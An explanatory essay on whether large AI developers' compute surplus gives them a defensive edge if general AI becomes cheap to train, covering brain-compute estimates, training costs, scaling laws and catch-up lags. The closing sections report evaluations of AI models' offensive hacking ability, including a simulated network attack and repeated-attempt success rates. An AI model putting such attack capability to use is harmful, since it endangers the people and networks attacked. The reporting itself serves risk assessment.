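# Whether compute-rich AI developers keep a defensive edge when general AI is cheap to train

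## What would it mean for general AI to be cheap to train?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, including learning jobs that nobody prepared it for. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to create one. If it takes a giant data center, only a few companies and states can build one, and governments can find them. But if a rack of rented chips is enough, thousands of groups can build one, and some of them will be careless or hostile. The big companies would still have thousands of times more computing power than these small groups, and they could use the same method. People who study AI risk disagree about whether that surplus would let the big companies protect everyone else.

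### Why today's models need data centers

"Compute" is the computing power that goes into making or using an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. People write large numbers in the form 1e14, which means a 1 followed by 14 zeros (100 trillion).

A computer trains a model by working through an enormous body of examples and repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model behaves. A developer pays for training once per model. Running the finished model, called inference, costs money each time it answers a question or carries out a task. Developers also use compute for research. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, sorts the largest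 developers' compute into research, training and inference.

Training a leading model takes a data center because a small set of chips would need far too long. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5e26 FLOP. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so there may well be larger runs that nobody outside has measured. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center chip, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s. One H100 would need almost 16,000 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, while 100,000 of them at full speed would need two months. Using fewer chips for longer helps only up to a point, since a very slow run finishes with outdated methods on outdated hardware. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers must either scale more slowly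 or use more chips. Poleg uses Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* to show that the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The brain as an existence proof

The argument that AGI could need far less compute starts with the human brain, which learns almost anything within a couple of decades and runs on about 20 watts. The amount of computation the brain does must therefore be enough for general intelligence. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount after consulting more than 30 experts.

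Carlsmith's main method, described in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, is to count signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions that pass these signals, and a typical cell fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. That gives 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, for a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and put less than 10% on needing more than 1e21. A cross-check that scaled up from the retina gave 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, depending on how the retina is modeled, so the middle of the range is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

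Carlsmith was asking what would be sufficient. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. Someone who counts them learns that this many bricks are enough for a bridge, but not whether a better builder could manage with a tenth of them.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks AI could match the brain with less computation than simulating its nerve cells would take. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he takes the lower figure for synapses, leans towards the lower firing rate and allows one FLOP per signal, but argues that even this overcounts. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which is slower by orders of magnitude. Copying nerve cells one by one is like simulating the calculator. Byrnes guesses that someone who understood the brain's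 method could program it directly onto a chip and use perhaps 100 times less computation, though he says he offers no justification for that number. He therefore treats 1e14 FLOP/s as a very generous upper limit on the computation needed.

The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card of 2023, performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with such a card could run, at human speed, an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His forecast assumes that the method for building the AGI has been widely known for about three years, so programmers have had time to refine it.

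Byrnes also considered memory. A 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized thousands of books, but he kept his headline odds. A 4090 holds only 24 gigabytes, and reading 100 would take a tenth of a second. If the higher figure is right, a single card looks marginal even if the rest of his estimate holds.

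### From running a mind to raising one

These figures are for running an AGI. Multiplying them by the time a person takes to grow up gives an estimate of the compute needed to train one. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so Byrnes's ceiling implies about 6e22 FLOP and Carlsmith's middle figure about 6e23 FLOP. A round number between them, 3e23 FLOP, is often used as the "lifetime" estimate, and is about 1,700 times less than the compute used to train Grok 4.

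In the online discussion of Byrnes's views in 2025, a commenter priced 3e23 FLOP at roughly $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The $200,000 estimate was fair at the time. An H100 running at 1e15 FLOP/s would need about 83,000 hours, and the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the chip at $2.79 an hour in July 2025, for a total of about $230,000. Rents have since risen. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour in November 2026, which puts the lifetime run at about $330,000, or $270,000 at the median rate for reserved chips. The two indexes use different methods, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also reported H100 rents up 40% in 2026 and attributed the increase to demand for AI models outpacing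 the supply of chips.

These figures are for chips running at full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. At 40% of that speed, the cost is about $800,000. This excludes the failed experiments that come before a working run, but it is still within the budget of a small startup.

Twenty years of learning may be the wrong basis for estimating training compute, however. Byrnes himself notes an odd difference between people and AI in the ratio of training compute to the compute for one year of work. The ratio is about 20 for a competent engineer, but the analyst Holden Karnofsky put it at several hundred million for AI, apparently by extrapolating from language models. At that ratio, a system that runs at 1e14 FLOP/s would need something like 1e30 FLOP of training, about 2,000 times the largest known run, and general AI would be expensive to train. One possible explanation is that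 evolution did most of the brain's training over millions of lifetimes, and a newborn starts with the results. Byrnes mostly rejects this because he thinks the inherited part of the design is simple enough for a small team to find by trial and error. He doesn't claim to have a good alternative explanation, and nobody can settle the question without an algorithm to examine.

### Sparse brains and dense chips

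Critics with hardware backgrounds dispute the other half of the estimate, the claim that a chip's FLOP are worth as much as the brain's. In a brain, few cells fire at any moment, and only the connections of the active cells are used. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for AI, reaches its rated speed on dense arithmetic, in which it multiplies whole tables of numbers, zeros included. If a programmer lays out 1e14 synapses as such a table, and only one possible connection in ten exists, the table has 1e15 entries. Updating it 100 times a second takes 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's ceiling.

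Memory bandwidth is a separate constraint. A chip has to fetch a connection's strength before using it in a calculation, and a single mind processing one stream of experience uses each fetched number about once. At one byte per operation, 1e14 operations a second requires fetching 1e14 bytes a second. A 4090 can fetch 1e12, so by this estimate the mind would need about 100 cards, however fast each one multiplies. The number of bytes fetched per operation falls when a chip handles many streams at once, as developers do when they train and serve models today, because the chip can reuse each number it fetches. Hardware analysts consider more than FLOP/s for this sort of reason. Jason Li's index of inference hardware, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, also compares chips by memory and by how they communicate with each other.

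Jacob Cannell, who founded the compute marketplace vast.ai, has argued that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory requirements rather than arithmetic. He also thinks the brain is near the limit of how much intelligence a conventional computer can get per watt. Intelligence per watt differs from intelligence per FLOP, but his view makes large, easy savings in compute seem less likely.

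Byrnes answers that these critics are still counting the compute needed to simulate the brain's parts, rather than the compute needed to do what those parts do. A programmer who knew what a cluster of cells computes would write that computation down directly and would not need a table of synapses. He also compares the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. One learning pass through GPT-3 takes about 3e11 FLOP. By his estimate, the language-related tenth of the cortex uses 3e12 FLOP on a thought lasting a third of a second. So the brain seems to get less thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, whereas the critics' argument requires it to get far more. The comparison is rough, since it assumes that one pass and one thought accomplish about the same amount. His biggest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that lets the brain work with little compute, and will make up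 for it by using much more.

The dispute matters a good deal for who could afford a training run. Here is the cost of twenty years of learning at three speeds, with every chip at its full rating and H100s at the November 2026 on-demand price:

| Assumed speed of the brain | Twenty years of learning | Time on one RTX 4090 | Cost on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 FLOP/s (Byrnes's ceiling) | 6e22 FLOP | 24 years | $70,000 |
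| 1e15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's "more likely than not") | 6e23 FLOP | 240 years | $700,000 |
| 1e17 FLOP/s (dense emulation) | 6e25 FLOP | 24,000 years | $70 million |

A great many people could afford the top two rows. Almost no small group could afford the bottom one, though it is still about an eighth of the largest known run. Cannell's figure falls in between. Renting a thousand gaming cards at Sarı's median of $0.48 an hour costs about $350,000 a month, and renting a thousand H100s costs nearly $3 million.

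### One training run, three sets of hardware

If training takes 3e23 FLOP, the lifetime estimate, it would take about 115 years on one RTX 4090, a month on about 1,400 of them, and 50 minutes for a developer with 100,000 data-center chips of 1e15 FLOP/s each. These times assume, unrealistically, that every chip runs at its full rated speed and that the work splits perfectly among them.

Byrnes's 75% was about running an AGI at human speed, which could be possible even if training one on a single gaming card took 115 years. But he also believes that people could train one on hardware that is abundant and impossible to trace, and in 2025 he said that a single consumer card might do it in many months. That would require training to take far less compute than the lifetime estimate. Byrnes allows for smarter programming to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100. If it does, matching a brain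 takes about 1e12 FLOP/s, twenty years at that rate comes to 6e20 FLOP, and a 4090 can do that in three months. The single-card claim is therefore consistent, but it depends on the factor of 100, for which Byrnes gives no argument. He expects, however, that researchers would use ten or so H100s for a couple of weeks, which is around 1e22 FLOP, still some 25 times less than the lifetime estimate.

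The large developer might also need days rather than 50 minutes, because learning in which each lesson builds on the last does not divide neatly among 100,000 chips. It would still have nearly 900 times the computing speed of the group with 1,400 gaming cards. Whether it could use the extra computing power to train a better system, and not just the same one sooner, depends on how much a larger training run improves the result.

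### A conditional question

Nobody has published a general learning algorithm that trains a system to broadly human-level ability with about as much compute as a human brain uses while a person grows up, or less. The problem arises if someone finds one and the method becomes known to others. The discoverer could be a large company or, as Byrnes thinks plausible, a startup or a university group.

A frontier developer is a developer with the most capable models at the time and very large amounts of compute. A trailing system can do what the frontier could do some months or years earlier, and the lag is the time it takes for a capability at the frontier to appear in a trailing system. The frontier developer has a defensive edge if its lead is large enough that it and those it helps can keep the harm from trailing systems tolerable.

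The hopeful view is that cheap AGI changes little about the balance of power, because relative capability matters most, and if a gaming PC can run a human-level mind, a data center can run something much more capable. This view assumes that the frontier developer stays ahead when everyone has the same algorithm, that the lag is long enough for defenders to find and fix what a trailing system could attack, and that being ahead protects people at all. Byrnes doubts the last assumption most. He argues that whether a system can design a pandemic depends on its own abilities, even if another system is much more capable. He adds that the owners of the more capable system might fail to coordinate, face an attack that is easier to carry out than to defend against, or never try to protect anyone else.

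## Does extra compute still pay once the algorithm is efficient?

The hopeful view assumes that a frontier developer stays ahead when everyone has the same algorithm. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) made the usual argument for this assumption by working out what happens to large and small developers as training gets cheaper for both.

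### One curve, two effects

Pilz and colleagues consider a developer that spends a sum of money, i, on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i). The algorithm determines how well a model performs after that many operations, p = f_a(b), provided the developer has enough data. Together these give p = f_c(i), where f_c is compute efficiency, or how much performance a given sum buys. f_c rises as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

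The curve f_c plots performance against spending and slopes upward, and better chips or algorithms raise the whole curve. A given level of performance then costs less, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance effect, as they call it, is that a given budget also buys more performance, for the biggest spenders as well as the smallest.

They describe how three groups gain an unspecified "Capability X", which a model has once its performance passes a certain level. To use invented budgets, suppose a large investor can spend $100 million, a mid-sized company $1 million and an individual $1,000. Training a model with X costs $1 billion, so nobody has one. When efficiency has improved tenfold, the large investor can train one. After a further hundredfold improvement the company can too, and after another thousandfold the individual can. By then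 the large investor has gone well past X and may have found a Capability Y that nobody else can afford. It doesn't need better researchers for this, because the same spending gives everyone the same performance, so whoever spends most passes each new threshold first.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to arrive in the same order, which would give the leader and governments some time to prepare before others catch up. But they get that time only if each efficiency gain is smaller than the gaps between budgets. If one discovery cuts the cost of X from $1 billion to $1,000, all three groups can have X as soon as they learn the method. The large investor can build something better, but it doesn't get X before the others do. An efficient general learning algorithm could cut costs this sharply.

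### Where the model can fail

The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement in efficiency, and that everyone can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. The first two probably understate large developers' lead, because these developers have raised their spending fastest, employ many of the best researchers, publish less than they used to and in some cases design their own chips. The third overstates the lead, because a small group can get a model without paying to train it if a developer releases the model's parameters or a thief copies them.

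To measure how much private methods matter, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They attributed 80% to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Know-how mattered more among smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in this respect. A skilled small group might therefore make up part of a thousandfold compute deficit, though an unskilled one would fall further behind. Some of these differences may only reflect how closely developers tuned their models to this kind of exam.

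A performance ceiling would weaken the argument more. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a thousand times more compute can't improve much on that. A ceiling can be technical, because there is nothing more to learn from the data, or practical, as with a voice control that needs to understand only twenty commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues for everyone else, so they catch up. Diminishing returns can have a similar result even without a definite ceiling. Pilz and colleagues mention that the leader could still benefit from running more copies of its model, and that in a direct contest, such as high-speed trading, a tiny edge may be worth a lot.

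Nobody knows whether general intelligence has a ceiling, or how far above human level that ceiling would be. Researchers have measured how quickly returns diminish in today's systems.

### A thousandfold advantage in numbers

Developers track the training of a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is reducible, and in many experiments it falls as a power of compute:

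reducible loss = A × C^-α

C is the training compute, A is a constant and the exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls.

Suppose α = 0.05 and a small developer's reducible loss is 1. A leader with 1,000 times the compute has a reducible loss of 1,000^-0.05, or about 0.71, which is 29% lower. If both then adopt an algorithm that is 100 times more efficient, which has the same effect as 100 times more compute, the small developer's loss falls to 0.79 and the leader's to 0.56. The leader's loss is still 29% lower, but the absolute gap has shrunk from 0.29 to 0.23, or by about 21%.

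Measured exponents are often higher than 0.05. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 from experiments with small language models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 0.155, from a well-known fit to larger models. The two values come from different data and ways of splitting up text, so they aren't strictly comparable.

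| Exponent | Leader's reducible loss with 1,000 times the compute | Shrinkage of the absolute gap when both gain 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (illustrative) | 29% lower | 21% |
| 0.093 (small language models) | 47% lower | 35% |
| 0.155 (larger language models) | 66% lower | 51% |

Steeper returns to compute give the leader a bigger relative advantage, but they also make the absolute gap close faster. The two developers appear to converge when we measure the difference in their losses, even though the ratio between them stays the same.

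### Converging on what?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when the performance gap between two developers must close. One is a frontier developer that keeps raising its spending exponentially, and the other has a fixed budget and benefits only from better chips and algorithms. If the performance measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap eventually goes to zero. If it has no limit, the gap vanishes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given certain conditions on the shape of the curve). That double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by only 0.7 when compute goes from 1e20 to 1e40 FLOP.

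Whether a gap in ability seems to close can often depend on how it is measured. Suppose that one system makes a mistake on 10% of steps and a better one on 1%, and that some years later the figures are 1% and 0.1%. The gap in accuracy has fallen from 9 percentage points to 0.9, which looks like convergence. But on a 100-step job that any mistake would ruin, the weaker system of the later pair succeeds 37% of the time and the better one 90%.

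Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. They assume that the task length at which the frontier model succeeds half the time doubles every seven months, and that the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. With their constants, the frontier model succeeds at 99% of one-hour tasks at the start of 2030, and the fixed-budget model at 86%. Five years later, the difference is one percentage point. Over the same five years, the task length at which each model succeeds half the time grows from about 320 hours to about 120,000 for the frontier model, and from about 8 hours to about 220 for the fixed-budget model. They call these figures stylized estimates, not forecasts.

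Both absolute ability and the gap between developers matter for defense. Reproducing a known software exploit takes a certain level of ability, and anything beyond that adds little. A developer with a fixed budget will eventually be able to cause that sort of harm, however far ahead the leader is. But when a defender has to outwit an attacker, the difference between their abilities matters.

### How many years a compute gap is worth

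The same reasoning converts a compute gap into time. Suppose the leader has k times the compute of a small group, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year for both. After t years the small group's unchanged budget does the work of g^t times as much compute as at the start. It matches what the leader could do at the start when g^t = k, which gives

lag = log(k) / log(g).

The result depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI reviewed estimates of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. The main published estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Epoch's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold, but it admits that the evidence is poor. Hardware improves more slowly, and Fogelson and colleagues use a recent estimate that performance per dollar for top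 data-center chips doubles every 2.25 years, or grows 1.36-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close a 100-fold gap | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36-fold (hardware alone) | 15 years | 22 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

If hardware prices halved every two years, as an older rule of thumb holds, the top right figure would be 20 years. For a group that rents its chips, even 22 years may currently be too short, because H100 rents have risen in 2026.

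The lead in time is therefore longest when the algorithm has stopped improving. If the algorithm is close to the best possible, few software gains remain, and a small group can catch up only as fast as chips get cheaper. The leader's surplus compute then gives it a lead of about two decades, compared with three years when algorithms are poor and improving tenfold a year.

The 22-year lead applies only to systems the small group can't yet train. If a human-level system costs a few hundred thousand dollars to train, the small group can have one immediately, and the lead covers only what a run 1,000 times larger can produce. That run might produce a far more capable system. But if there is a ceiling just above human level, the system might be barely better, and being two decades ahead would then give the leader little advantage in capability. In the loss example with an exponent of 0.05, the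 leader's reducible loss is 29% lower whether the lag is two years or twenty.

The small group could also shorten its lag by raising more money. A budget ten times larger cuts the lag by a year when efficiency improves tenfold a year, and by seven and a half years when only hardware improves. Slow progress therefore makes the lead longer, but pooling resources then takes more years off it. Copying a finished model avoids the wait altogether, and in practice open-weight models have often trailed the frontier by less than a year.

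The formula also assumes that the leader's compute advantage stays the same. If the leader triples its spending every year, as in the example from Fogelson and colleagues, a developer on a fixed budget falls about five months further behind each year, even as all their percentage scores converge.

### The case for convergence

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* presents the strongest version of the view that extra compute stops mattering. "Meek" models are those that a developer trains or runs on a small budget. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both. They put the resulting compute into a standard equation for language models:

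loss = 1070 × C^-0.155 + 1.7

The gap starts at zero because both developers start with the same amount of compute. It widens as the leader's compute grows faster, then narrows because each further doubling of compute reduces loss by less. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it falls to about 0.09, although the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute. After twenty years it is about 0.01.

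The authors also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of the two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The judge needs about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the gap peaks, and more than 200 after twenty years. The leader's advantage on benchmarks also rises and then disappears, though it lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. The authors think the period when the gap is wide may be a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few large developers and those developers can work out safety procedures before everyone has similar models.

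The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on how the lead is measured. After ten years in this model, the leader's reducible loss is about a seventh of the other developer's, so the leader is far ahead when the two are compared as a ratio. The timing also depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, the value estimated in an earlier study of language models, the gap takes about a decade to peak.

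A more basic limitation is that the equation describes systems learning to predict a fixed body of human text. That text contains a limited amount to learn, and both developers' systems eventually learn nearly all of it. The authors say they are unsure what happens when systems learn from their own experience or from data that other models write. They also note that a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability, since predicting ordinary text rarely requires arithmetic, for example. A general learning algorithm of the sort Byrnes has in mind would keep learning from whatever it tried, much as a person does. *Meek Models* gives little reason to expect that two such systems would converge.

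### Gains that need a large budget

Several experiments suggest that a better algorithm often helps small and large developers by different factors. The lag formula and the *Meek Models* calculation both assume that the factor is the same.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided past improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. They measured each by how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. They classed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as dependent on scale and estimated its gain at 20- to 50-fold. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, helps at any scale, but its gain was only 1.67-fold.

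They then trained two small models, one with about 50 million parameters and one with 110 million. Two techniques that they expected to need scale made the smaller model less efficient. Sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only part of the earlier text, cut efficiency to 0.52 times the baseline, and a memory-saving technique called multi-query attention cut it to 0.67 times. In the larger model both nearly matched the baseline, at 0.96 and 0.93. This fits their account, although neither technique had yet produced a gain. A bundle of three improvements that should have worked equally well at any scale made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient but the larger one only 1.8 times, so techniques don't divide cleanly into those that depend on scale and those that don't.

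*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides more direct evidence. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated to the compute used by leading models in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. At 1e16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

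If that is right, small developers catch up more slowly than the frontier's rate of progress implies. A 20-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.3-fold a year. Cheaper hardware raises that to about 1.8-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold gap takes roughly 12 years to close.

There are good reasons to doubt a lag that long. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains more of the progress than better algorithms do, and the experiments didn't vary the data. Mertens and colleagues found that among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low exam score fell 50-fold in about two years, much faster than 1.8-fold a year. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one,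 may explain part of that drop. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Small developers can progress quickly this way, but only after someone has trained the large model.

The need for scale may also affect who can discover new methods. Josephson (2025), who worked on the Sanderson study, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that methods dependent on scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms. A researcher with a few chips could test such a method, see no benefit and discard it. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though fewer of the world's experiments are run at full frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company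 now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get.

None of this rules out an efficient general learning algorithm. Such an algorithm would be an exception to the pattern because, by definition, it works on a small budget, and we can't tell from the history of language models whether such exceptions exist. That history is still relevant to what happens after one is found. If the new algorithm also improves faster with added compute than today's methods do, having a thousand times more compute gives a developer a bigger relative advantage than it does now.

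### Compute and playing strength

Board games are closer to a defender facing an attacker, because the goal is to beat an opponent. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated the programs by Elo, the chess rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins.

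Between beginner level and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. At the same rate, a thousandfold advantage would be 1,500 points, and the weaker program would win roughly one game in 5,600. Only the ratio of compute matters, so if both programs switched to an algorithm that was 100 times more efficient, the odds would not change as long as neither was close to perfect play.

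Jones noticed that a simple game gives similar odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Extra compute in Hex may amount to having more strategies to choose from, but Jones says the similarity could be a coincidence.

Later work found the same pattern in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago. Ratings can be misleading when programs play only each other, so Neumann and Gros also rated their Connect Four programs against separate solver programs of varying strength. Strength rose with network size at almost the same rate by both measures. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the results for all three games as a power law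 in playing strength, where a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. On Jones's figures for Hex, the exponent is about 1.25, so strength grows slightly faster than compute.

Hex also has a limit, perfect play, which takes little compute to reach on a small board. Jones could train a program to play 9×9 Hex perfectly in under three hours on one gaming graphics card, after which no amount of compute helps an opponent against it. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that continues on larger boards, a developer with a thousand times more compute than a rival could reach perfect play on boards three sizes larger than the rival could, but not four. Outside games, whether a leader's extra compute is decisive similarly depends on how far performance can improve beyond what a developer with little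 compute can achieve. In chess, stronger programs still beat weaker ones, but their extra strength makes no difference against a human champion, who already loses to a program on a cheap phone.

In Jones's programs, more compute during play could also make up for less compute in training. On the 9×9 board, a program with a tenth of the training compute played equally well if it searched about 15 times as many continuations before each move.

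## What can spare compute do after training?

Suppose that training runs above a certain size stop producing better models, so the frontier developer and a small group have equally capable ones. The developer still has a thousand times more compute for running its model. Jones's Hex programs could make up for weaker training by searching longer before each move, and a language model can similarly use more compute to reason longer about a problem. The developer can also run more copies, make many attempts at one task and keep the best, or test ideas for improving the next model.

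### More copies, and slightly faster ones

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of tokens a company's chips can generate in a day to estimate how large an AI workforce the company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 1e13 tokens a day, and models produced about 500,000 tokens each in test runs of up to eight hours on AI research tasks. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system takes about as much compute to run as today's systems do.

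By the same arithmetic, a group with a thousandth of OpenAI's compute would have 20,000 researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. The small group would therefore have enough researchers for almost any single project. OpenAI's millions of additional researchers would help mainly with work that splits into separate pieces, such as checking a million programs for flaws.

Research is harder to split among copies of a model. Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that when two teams do the same research, the second result adds almost nothing. Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate each other's work because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

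The developer also can't use a thousand times more chips to make one copy of its model think a thousand times faster. A model writes each token after the previous one, and many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier results. Trammell argues that more compute adds parallel streams of work, but only better technology, such as faster chips, speeds up each stream. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, a thousand copies finish it about ten times faster than one copy, and a million copies are barely faster than a thousand.

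### Longer runs

Researchers measure the effect of longer runs with a model's time horizon, METR's term for how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person three hours. Peters (June 2025) found that the best models had a horizon of 6 minutes on hacking tasks.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a similar measurement in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten security experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimated that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the fivefold increase in tokens raised the horizon as much as about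 ten months of progress would. Trailing groups can also extend an older model's horizon by giving it more tokens.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of the larger token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, describes the 10-million-token test as a rerun of the tasks the model had failed. If so, some of the improvement may have come from a second try.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular also found gains from longer runs, reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow, while older models gained less. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30%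 with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would add some 50 points, but the last doubling would use half of all the tokens and add only 5 of those points.

Most of these gains were also cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so a small group could pay for the same runs. Beyond some budget the cost per success rises, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from or chosen an approach that won't work.

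Nobody has found where the returns to extra tokens flatten for the best models. AISI capped runs at 2.5 million tokens in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) because without a cap the newest models solved too many tasks for it to calculate a time horizon. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a small company's network, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and thought more would probably have helped. The simulated network had no active defenses. AISI also notes that results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

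### Many attempts at one task

Instead of one long run, a developer can make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's first tests of the model. At that success rate, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, prices each attempt at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten. This estimate may be too high, since its price per token is about a hundred times that of AISI's cheaper runs, but a well-funded criminal group could pay $125,000.

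| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

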